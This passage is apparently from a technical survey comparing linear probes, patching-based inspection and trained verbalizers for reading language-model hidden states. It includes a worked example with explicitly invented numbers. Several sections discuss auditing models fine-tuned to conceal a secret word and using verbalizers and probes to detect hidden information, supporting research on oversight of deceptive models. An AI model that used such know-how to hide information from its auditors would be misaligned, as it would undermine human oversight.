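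When the model answered a question wrongly under both ordinary prompts, turning the state gave the right answer 64% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. The reasoning had therefore passed through states from which the model could have answered correctly, but, as with the two-step questions, the original run did not use that information and reached a wrong conclusion. Where the reasoning ended correctly, we don't know whether it relied on the states that worked. To find out, researchers would have to alter those states while the model is reasoning and check whether its conclusion changes.

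## Interpreters trained to describe hidden states

The interpreter in a Patchscope has learned to continue text, but its training did not include patched hidden states. The researcher therefore relies on a vector from one run making sense in the middle of another. Since 2024, several groups have instead trained the interpreter to read these vectors. They fine-tune a language model on hidden states paired with questions and correct answers, which produces a trained verbalizer.

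Training an interpreter requires labelled data, which patching had avoided. A probe needs new labels for each property, whereas an interpreter is trained once on labels for many properties and can then take new questions without more labels or training. The quality of its answers depends on how well it generalizes from the training questions to the new ones.

### From LatentQA to Activation Oracles

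Pan and colleagues introduced this approach in *LatentQA*. They generated conversations that begin with a system prompt (standing instructions that a chat model receives before the user's message), such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. They saved hidden states from part of each conversation and fine-tuned a language model to answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" In some examples, the states come only from the user's message, so the fine-tuned model has to find traces of the earlier instruction in them.

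*Activation Oracles*, from December 2025, extends the method to a much wider range of questions. An oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder for each saved state, and the question. For three states from a film review, it could read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers change the vector at each placeholder $i$ to

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

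where $h_i$ is the oracle's own vector and $v_i$ is the saved state. Suppose $h_i=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $v_i=(0,20)$, which has length 20. The formula shrinks the saved state to $(0,5)$ and adds it, which gives $(3,9)$.

A Patchscope would have replaced $(3,4)$ instead of adding to it. The researchers also tried replacement, but the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training. With addition, the content of the question mark stays in the sum, but the same placeholder appears in every training example, so the oracle can learn to discount it. The formula also discards the length of the saved state, so the oracle cannot distinguish $(0,20)$ from $(0,2)$. A linear probe on the raw states would usually give them different scores.

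### A million examples in ten hours

The training set combines three kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Number | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, from *LatentQA* | 64,000 | Questions about the assistant's instructions |
| Classification | 336,000 | Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true |
| Neighbouring text | 600,000 | The words just before or after the tokens whose states it receives |

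The classification examples come from seven existing datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, verb tense and the gender of the person in a text. The neighbouring-text examples need no labels, because the answer is already in the text. They also seem to improve the oracle's performance. With the total held at 400,000 examples, an oracle trained on 60% neighbouring text did better on most tests than one trained only on the other two kinds. Training on the full million examples improved the results further.

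Training an interpreter to recover the words that came before a token also trains it to invert text, so it may strengthen the shortcut that Li and colleagues warned about. To make that shortcut harder, the researchers used a single state in two thirds of the classification examples.

All the training states come from the original model, at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth. The researchers keep the interpreter's own weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a relatively small set of added weights. Training took about 10 hours for Qwen3-8B on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, and about 90 hours of processor time for Llama 3.3 70B on the newer H200.

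### Trained and untrained interpreters compared

In *Activation Oracles*, the Patchscopes baseline is the same model with the same prompt and injection but without the training. On seven classification datasets left out of training, the untrained models scored near chance and the oracles did clearly better. The researchers think the untrained models probably failed more because they are sensitive to the prompt's format than because they lack the basic ability. The test therefore shows how much training adds to this set-up, and a Patchscope with a prompt written for the task might have done better.

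Some of the new datasets also resemble the old ones. The oracle was trained to decide whether a text is about a man and whether it mentions a given name, and the new questions include whether a historical figure is male and whether a headline is about Donald Trump. The experiment compares the oracle with less-trained versions of itself, not with probes, so it does not show how much accuracy a researcher loses by asking the oracle in words instead of using a probe.

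Zhao and colleagues ran trained and untrained interpreters on the same task. They saved the hidden state at the last token of a short text, then asked each interpreter one question about the text's gist and one about a detail. Another language model judged the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained methods Patchscopes and SelfIE scored 0.03 and 0.12, while the trained methods, an Activation Oracle and LatentQA, scored 0.42 and 0.48, each at its best layer. Training on similar questions gave the trained methods an advantage, but the gap is very large.

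PersonaQA tests whether a verbalizer can report facts that the inspected model has learned but the source text leaves out. *Activation Oracles* rebuilt its shuffled version with 100 invented people. Average accuracy on three open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training set. Accuracy on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the choice of training data made no clear difference for that model.

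The 14% figure is hard to judge, partly because often only three to five people shared an answer, which is too few to train a probe for comparison. The inspected models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Running the oracle on the original model, which never learned the facts, would show how many of the oracle's correct answers are lucky guesses.

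The secret-word test is harder to pass by chance. Each of twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about one word without saying it, and the oracle has to name the word from the hidden states. It succeeded 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals, which was based on the logit lens. The result depends heavily on which states the oracle receives. An oracle trained only on the *LatentQA* data scored 4.4% with the states of the whole prompt and 21.6% with the single state at the start of the assistant's reply, a difference as large as the one between the two methods.

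### One interpreter for several models

An Activation Oracle reads the model it was copied from, or fine-tuned versions of that model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues mapped states from one model to another, but only within a model family. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes an interpreter that can work across families. For each inspected model and layer, the researchers train an adapter, a network that converts a hidden state into a series of vectors that the interpreter processes like words. They first train the adapter to reproduce the source text, using about 469,000 examples, and then train it together with a LoRA on the interpreter to answer 950,000 questions.

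When Qwen3-4B interpreted hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B, its answers had an average BERTScore of 0.37. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer. Llama scored 0.38 when reading its own states, so using an interpreter from a different model family lowered the score only slightly. Reusing an interpreter trained on Qwen's states and training only a new adapter gave 0.35. Patchscopes and SelfIE scored about −0.15 and −0.14 on the same questions.

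The researchers also tested the fine-tuned interpreter without the adapter's output, so that it received no information from the hidden state. It still did much better on classification than the original interpreter, but it remained weak on facts and summaries, which it could not guess from the question. A trained verbalizer's score on yes-or-no questions may therefore partly reflect patterns learned from the training answers, and researchers need to run it without a hidden state to find out how much.

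Another of their experiments tests whether labels collected once are enough for new kinds of questions. An interpreter trained only on classification and summaries scored 0.14 on factual questions. Training on all three tasks together raised this to 0.36 and left the other tasks unaffected. Adding the factual questions in a later round worked equally well for facts, but the score on the original tasks fell from 0.31 to 0.20. A user can ask a trained interpreter anything, but someone may have to collect more labels and retrain it if its training did not cover that kind of question.

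### Learning from reconstruction

A *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, needs no questions or answers. It has two parts. A verbalizer writes a description of a hidden state $z$, and a reconstructor turns the description back into a vector $\hat{z}$, without access to the original state. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the reward for a description as

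$$r = -2\,\bigl(1-\cos(z,\hat{z})\bigr)$$

where $\cos$ is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and −4 for the worst possible one. Reinforcement learning adjusts both parts to raise it.

To judge the result, researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average reconstruction error}}{\sigma^2}$$

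The error is $-r$, and $\sigma^2$ measures how widely ordinary hidden states spread around their average. With a cosine of 0.9, the error is 0.2, and if $\sigma^2$ were 0.5, the FVE would be 0.6. An FVE near zero means the descriptions help no more than knowing the average state.

A high FVE is evidence that the descriptions distinguish one state from another, since the reconstructor cannot recover the right state from a vague text that fits every state. It does not show that each statement in a description is true. For example, the verbalizer might describe the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a British princess born in 1963. Diana was born in 1961, but if the reconstructor produces almost the same vector for either year, the mistake barely changes the FVE. The two parts also train together, so they could in principle develop a private code in which "velvet" stands for France.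 Zhao and colleagues mention both problems, citing work by Dingeto. One way to check a particular claim is to change it and run the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction is equally good, the high FVE is not evidence for that claim.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether the descriptions follow the content of a vector by doing arithmetic with hidden states. For example, France is to Paris as Japan is to Tokyo, so they would take the state at "Paris", subtract the one at "France", add the one at "Japan", and check whether the description of the result mentions the target, Tokyo. They tried about 30,000 such combinations on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. With states taken at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions mentioned the target, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

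The verbalizer might have described Japan and mentioned its capital along the way. The researchers therefore looked at cases where the description of the third word alone never mentioned the target, and the combined vector still produced it 77% to 82% of the time. This makes a private code unlikely for ordinary words like these. But the test checks only whether the target appears, so a description that names Tokyo would pass even if everything else in it were wrong.

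They also applied the autoencoders to the difference between a fine-tuned model's state and the original model's state for the same text. For most of the secret-word models, the description of this difference contained the secret word. The method was less successful at detecting models fine-tuned on harmful advice. It beat a method that uses only the models' replies, but it did not beat the best existing methods.

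### An oracle that misses the word it trained on

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that training an oracle on a fine-tuned model's own states made it worse at reading them, though an auditor who suspects the model is hiding something might expect such training to help. The researchers made twenty versions of Qwen3-8B, each concealing one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). Half of the models give hints about their word and the other half refuse to. They then trained oracles on the usual examples, but with states taken from these fine-tuned models, and asked each oracle for the secret word.

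The table gives the results for models that give hints and that had no ordinary chat data in their fine-tuning:

| States used to train the oracle | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 94% | 99% |
| From a model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| From a model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles did worse on models that refuse to give hints, and the differences were smaller. The blind spot is specific to the word, not the inspected model. When a model concealed both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on the moon model did the reverse. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout training but hardly ever relevant to the right answer.

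The word does seem to reach the oracle. The researchers trained linear probes on the oracle's own hidden states near its last layer, and when the inspected model was giving hints, the probes identified the word about 93% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But when they applied the logit lens to the same states, "leaf" typically ranked 8,788th in the vocabulary for the oracle trained on the leaf model, and 3rd for the oracle trained on the original model. Switching off the trained adapter in layers 18 to 23 restored the most probability to the missing word, which suggests that the oracle takes in the information but loses it before it answers.

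This is the clearest case so far of a probe finding what a verbalizer fails to report, but the 93% figure probably overstates the probes' advantage. The probes only had to choose among five words, while the oracle could write anything. The probes also took as input an average over the oracle's written answer, so if the oracle always wrote "tree" when the correct word was "leaf", a probe could learn that pattern.

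The probes may also have recognised the fine-tuned model instead of the word. Only two inspected models concealed each word, and states from both appeared in the training and the test data. The researchers acknowledge this weakness for a similar set of probes on the inspected models' states. Those probes were at least 98% accurate even when the model was answering questions unrelated to the secret word. The oracle trained on the original model provides stronger evidence that the information was available, because it named the word 94% of the time from the same kind of states.

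### Certain of everything

*Activation Oracles* warns that its oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech compared ways to measure that confidence, using four oracles, twenty secret words, and 6,000 questions for each oracle and method. The simplest method was to ask the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right 22% of the time.

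They also tried *forced choice*, in which the researcher supplies the twenty possible words and the oracle's probabilities decide among them. The AUROC columns show how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Oracle | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUROC, written number | AUROC, agreement of 20 answers | AUROC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
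| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

For Qwen3.6-27B, the written number was on average higher when the answer was wrong.

Forced choice also improved accuracy. When an oracle answered freely and got the word wrong, it usually gave a generic word such as "secret" or "password" rather than another word from the list. In a third to a half of these cases, forced choice found the right word from the same states. The oracle had information that its free answer left out, so a wrong or empty answer is weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the information.

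Forced choice gives the oracle a fixed list of answers, like the one a probe has from the start. Part of the gap between a probe and a verbalizer may therefore come from the form of the answer, and a fair comparison would offer both the same list. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has no such list and has to use free answers, but can still use agreement among repeated answers to decide which to check first.

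Using a trained verbalizer still requires choosing a layer. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B was trained on states from three depths, but in a preliminary test its accuracy was 6% at half depth and 41% at three-quarters depth. Torrielli and colleagues could measure this difference only because they knew the secret words.

### Names for patients it cannot identify

In the secret-word test, many wrong answers are easy to spot, because nobody would take "password" for a discovery. Zhao and colleagues found a more dangerous kind of error with 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes. Each summary gives the patient's name, age, sex and main complaint, and most add a further finding. They saved Llama 3.1 8B's state at the last token and asked each verbalizer for these details. The table includes their own method, which rebuilds the text and lets a separate model answer from it, and a model that answers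 without any information about the patient. All figures are percentages:

| Method | Right name | Invented name | Age within two years | Right sex | Main complaint | Further finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 8 | 87 | 32 | 100 | 46 | 4 |
| Activation Oracle | 1 | 99 | 33 | 99 | 52 | 1 |
| LatentQA | 9 | 90 | 39 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Rebuilt text | 3 | 10 | 27 | 70 | 51 | 12 |
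| No information | 0 | 0 | 20 | 70 | 11 | 0 |

The trained verbalizers got nearly every patient's sex right and about half of the complaints, so they were clearly reading something from the state. They gave names just as confidently, but invented them in 87% to 99% of cases. Someone who checked a few answers about sex and complaint would have good reason to trust the verbalizer, and would then accept the invented names.

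Rebuilding the text first avoids most of the invented names, mainly because the reconstruction tends to leave the name out. But it did not recover more correct names, and it did no better on the patient's sex than a model with no information. The verbalizers always answer, probably because nearly every question in their training had an answer. Asking them for the name when a summary doesn't contain one would measure how often they give a name regardless of the hidden state. Adding such examples to the training set, with "not stated" as the correct answer, might train them not to guess.

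## Choosing between the methods, and what to do when they disagree

A researcher who can list the possible answers and has labelled examples of each should normally train a probe. One who can't list them has to start with a patched prompt. The table adds the other considerations ("patching" here means patching-based inspection):

| Situation | Start with | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Short, known list of answers | Probe | It cannot return an answer outside the list |
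| Unknown answers, or a different one for nearly every case | Patching | The interpreter may answer from memory |
| A dozen or two labels | Patching, if the model can state the fact in ordinary text | Choosing layers and wording still takes some labels |
| Hundreds of labels | Probe | Test it on a source left out of training |
| One-off look at a few states | Patching | Try several wordings |
| Continuous monitoring | Probe | It misses risks that nobody thought of |
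| Early layers | Patching | The interpreter's own layers may do the work |
| Late layers | Probe | The model may not use what the probe reads |
| Calibrated score | Probe | Calibration needs labelled validation data |
| Description in words | Patching or a trained verbalizer | Fluent details can be false |

These rows can conflict. Monitoring for rare misbehaviour calls for a probe, but there may be only a few examples to train it on. Negative examples are plentiful, and adding them helps. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new positive examples. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, probably because the probes learned the style of the synthetic text. Spam is an easy concept, though, and they tested only one layer per model, so subtler misbehaviour may need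 far more examples.

If a researcher doesn't know the answers but will eventually need scores for many texts, she can use patching to draw up the set of labels and a probe to apply them.

### A worked example: an athlete's sport

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hidden state at the end of an athlete's name carries the athlete's sport. Her numbers are invented, but the task comes from *Fact Finding* (2023), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which used Pythia 2.8B and 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. In that study, a linear probe read the sport poorly right after the first two layers but was about 90% accurate by layer 6. It worked nearly as well when the prompt contained only the name.

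She first prompts her model, in ordinary text, for the sport each athlete plays. She keeps the athletes for whom the model gives the correct sport a probability above 50%, as the Google DeepMind team did. If she accepted any correct answer, random guessing among three sports would be right for a third of the athletes whose sport the model hadn't learned, and she would mistake those guesses for knowledge.

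To find candidate answers, she runs the model on sentences such as "I have a photo of Michael Jordan" for 100 athletes and inserts the state at the end of each name into "The sport played by x". Of the 100 continuations, 64 mention basketball, baseball or American football, 9 mention tennis, which she had not expected, and the rest mention no sport. She uses these four sports as her label set. She could have taken a list of sports from an encyclopedia, but many other properties have no such list. Each athlete's label should still come from an encyclopedia, because a probe trained on the readouts would learn to copy the interpreter's mistakes.

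She then takes 700 other athletes, equally divided among the four sports: 400 for training, 100 for validation and 200 for the final test. On the validation set she chooses layer 12 as the source layer for both methods and layer 4 as the insertion layer. Because both methods read the same state, a disagreement between them cannot come from a difference in source layers. The test gives these invented results:

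| | Probe | Patched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Real hidden states | 88% | 61% |
| Control | 26% (trained on random labels) | 11% (state from an athlete in another sport) |
| No hidden state | 41% (classifier using the spelling of the name) | 25% ("x" left in place) |

The spelling of an athlete's name gives some clue to their sport because it hints at a country, and different sports are popular in different countries. If "x" is left in place, the model always writes "football", which is right for a quarter of the athletes.

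The probe was not trained on the test athletes, so it cannot have memorised their sports, and it does more than twice as well as spelling alone would allow. The state therefore very likely contains information about the sport. The patched prompt's output is weaker evidence for this, because the interpreter could recall the sport from a state that only identified the athlete.

For a causal test, she needs a prompt in which the model's next word reveals the sport, such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". She uses a method from *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions. It changes only the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction. Let $h$ be the state for a basketball player, $g$ the state for a baseball player, and $\hat{w}$ the difference between the probe's weights for the two sports, scaled to length 1. The new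 state is

$$h' = h + (g\cdot\hat{w} - h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

With $\hat{w}=(1,0)$, $h=(2,1)$ and $g=(-3,5)$, the new state is $(-3,1)$. The first number now comes from the baseball player, and the second is unchanged.

In 100 such pairs, the model's answer changes from basketball to baseball 55 times, compared with 3 times when she uses a random direction. Copying the whole state changes it 90 times, but this would happen even if the state carried only the athlete's identity. Swapping only the sport component leaves most of the identity in place, so it is better evidence that later layers use the information about the sport. The narrower swap can also disturb the model less. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* found that copying the whole vector restored the original behaviour much less faithfully than changing the single component.

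The result applies to prompts that ask for the sport. In the sentence about the photo, the model may have looked up the sport without using it.

Both methods were right for 116 of the 200 test athletes, the probe alone for 60, the patched prompt alone for 6, and neither for 18. The same four outcomes can occur for a property as a whole, and each needs a different follow-up.

### Both methods find the information

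Two matching answers are not independent confirmation, since both methods read the same vector. There are three main explanations:

- The state contains the sport, and the model uses it.
- The state contains the sport, but no later computation reads it.
- The state contains only something related, such as the athlete's identity or country. The interpreter then recalls the sport, while the probe relies on the correlation.

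Testing the probe on athletes from the same country who play different sports helps rule out the last explanation, and a causal test distinguishes between the other two.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes this problem in research on whether models plan their rhymes. Its probes could read information about the rhyme from the state at a line break, but attention may have copied that information from the earlier rhyme word without the model using it to write the next line. The paper also warns that its verses, which Claude wrote, may have quirks that inflate the probes' accuracy. It then used activation patching.

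### Only the probe finds it

The interpreter may have failed to put the information into words, or the probe may have learned the task from its labels or from a flaw in the dataset. An easy first step is to give both methods the same list of answers. Suppose the researcher scores the interpreter by comparing the probabilities it gives to the four sports, and it now gets 148 athletes right instead of 122. Then at least 26 of its earlier failures came from the form of the answer. If a gap between the methods remains, she can try other wordings and insertion layers, and test the probe on names from a new source.

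The best evidence on information that a probe can read but a model does not state comes from *Structured but Silent*, which Choo and colleagues published in October 2026. It tested prompting, not patching. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the definitions of their three properties, four worked examples and a request, and asked it to classify the request in words. The results for the 920 test requests were:

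| All three labels right | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Probes and prompted answer | 64.4% |
| Probes only | 29.6% |
| Prompted answer only | 3.6% |
| Neither | 2.4% |

The other three models showed the same pattern, with the probes ahead by 25 to 38 percentage points. Choo and colleagues conclude that the information is present in the hidden states but does not reliably appear in the models' outputs.

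Much of the gap may instead come from the training data, since the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests and the prompt contained four examples. Choo and colleagues also trained three classifiers on only the text of the same 1,600 requests. These got all three labels right for 83% to 86% of requests, compared with 54% to 69% for the prompted models. A classifier can therefore beat a model's prompted answers without access to the model's hidden states.

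A second test, on 220 requests with misleading wording, gives better evidence that the hidden states contribute something. One such request quotes a report titled "Current Stock" and asks for a number already given in the request. The Llama probes got all three labels right for 60% of these requests, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers.

Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or further training might elicit the same labels, and that they did not test whether the models use the information when choosing a tool. Fine-tuning the model on the same 1,600 examples to answer in words would make the comparison fairer. Inserting the saved states into a classification prompt would show whether a patched readout fails on the same requests.

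Direct evidence also shows that patching can miss information that affects a model's output. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave three small models descriptions of 200 objects without their names, each ending in "This object is called", and inserted the state from the end of each description into two different prompts. In a Patchscope prompt, the right name ranked little better than chance among eleven candidates, even at the best layer. The other prompt also ended in "This object is called" but had no real description. There, states from three quarters of the way through the model made the right name at least about a hundred times more likely than states from unrelated descriptions did.

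That comparison is lenient, because a state that conveys only the general kind of object would also pass. The advantage over states from descriptions of a similar object was only about twofold in two of the models. The study also has a single author, who used AI agents to run the experiments and draft the text. Still, one target prompt's failure did not mean the states lacked information about the name. A failed readout is weak evidence that information is absent, whether it comes from patching or from a trained verbalizer, which can fail on particular words.

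### Only the patched prompt finds it

This result has more possible explanations:

- The interpreter supplied the answer from memory or by a lucky guess.
- The answer was missing from the probe's label set, or had too few training examples.
- The state contains the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

Checking the label set requires no new experiments. Running the prompt unpatched, and then with a mismatched state patched in, tests for guessing. Training a small non-linear probe on enough data tests the last explanation.

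The interpreter's own memory is the hardest explanation to rule out. In Pythia 2.8B, Google DeepMind found that the first two layers combine the parts of an athlete's name and the next few look up the sport, with little need for attention to other tokens. If a researcher inserts a state from layer 2 at layer 2 of a target prompt, the interpreter can probably look up the sport itself, even though the inspected model had not yet computed it.

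She could insert the same state at layer 10, after the layers that do most of the lookup. If the interpreter no longer gives the answer, but does give it when a state from layer 12 is inserted at the same position, the sport probably came from the interpreter's layers rather than the original state.

Teaching new facts only to the inspected model, as with PersonaQA, is more direct but requires fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also suggest collecting questions that the inspected model and the interpreter answer differently, then checking whether the interpreter's answer changes when it receives the inspected model's state.

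Another option is to separate proposing answers from scoring them, as the Concept Lens method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* does. It scores candidates by how well they match the hidden state, not by how likely a model is to write them. Keeping the candidates fixed while changing the state shows whether the ranking depends on the state.

### Neither method finds it

If neither method finds the information, it may be absent, or it may be at another token or layer. The model may never have learned the fact. Both methods may also have failed for separate reasons, such as too few labels for the probe and a poorly worded prompt for patching.

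A failed linear probe rules out only information that the probe could have learned to extract from its training data. If only five of 400 training athletes play tennis, failure on tennis players is very weak evidence about what the states encode. A small test set also makes failure harder to interpret. With 200 test athletes and four equally common sports, random guessing would average 25%, but chance can move the score by about six points in either direction, so a score of 29% could reflect guessing or a faint signal.

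A useful next step is to run both methods on a case where the answer must be available, for example by changing the sentence to "I have a photo of the basketball player Michael Jordan". If both still fail, the problem is probably in the set-up.

If they succeed there but not on the original sentence, the researcher can copy the whole state from one athlete to another in a prompt that asks for the sport. If the answer changes, the state carries information that determines the sport, even though neither method could read it. If the answer stays the same, she can repeat the test at other tokens and layers. She can reasonably conclude that the information is absent only if all of these tests fail, and then only for the tokens and layers she tested.

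### What a report should disclose

Small choices can change either method's score considerably, so readers need to know at least the following:

| | Probe | Patching-based inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Model version, token, layer, and how the researcher chose the layer | The same, plus the insertion layer |
| Materials | Sources of texts and labels, examples per class, and how the test data differ from the training data | Exact wording of every target prompt tried, and any filter for facts the interpreter knows |
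| Tool | Type of classifier, penalty and rescaling | Interpreter model, any mapping or training, and sampling settings |
| Scoring | Results for each class and at the chosen threshold | Rule for matching text, and number of attempts per state |
| Controls | Control task, text-only classifier, new source | Unpatched prompt, mismatched state, text-only baseline |
| Use by the model | Causal test, or a statement that there was none | The same |

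A report should also include the uncertainty of its scores. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how models infer a conversation partner's expertise, trained probes on states of 8,192 numbers with far fewer examples. The researchers fixed the penalty in advance instead of choosing the value with the best-looking results. Each test fold had only about 9 to 11 examples per class, so they report confidence intervals and ask readers to rely on the pattern across layers rather than any single accuracy.

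Related examples need special care because they are not independent evidence. To estimate the uncertainty of their 26-point gap, Choo and colleagues resampled each family of eight requests, all versions of one scenario, as a unit. This gave a 95% interval of 23.4 to 28.6 points.

A study that combines several methods should report each result separately. Before the main measurements, Cárdenas Piepereit set a rule that a causal test had to agree with at least one of two readouts. All nine combinations of model and description type passed, although the Patchscope stayed near chance in most of them. The paper reports this openly and lists its departures from the original plan. A summary that reported only "agreement between readout and causal test" would have hidden the Patchscope's failure.

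For patched readouts, a report should also print a random sample of the generated texts, failures included. A few well-chosen examples can make a method look reliable even when most of its output is wrong.
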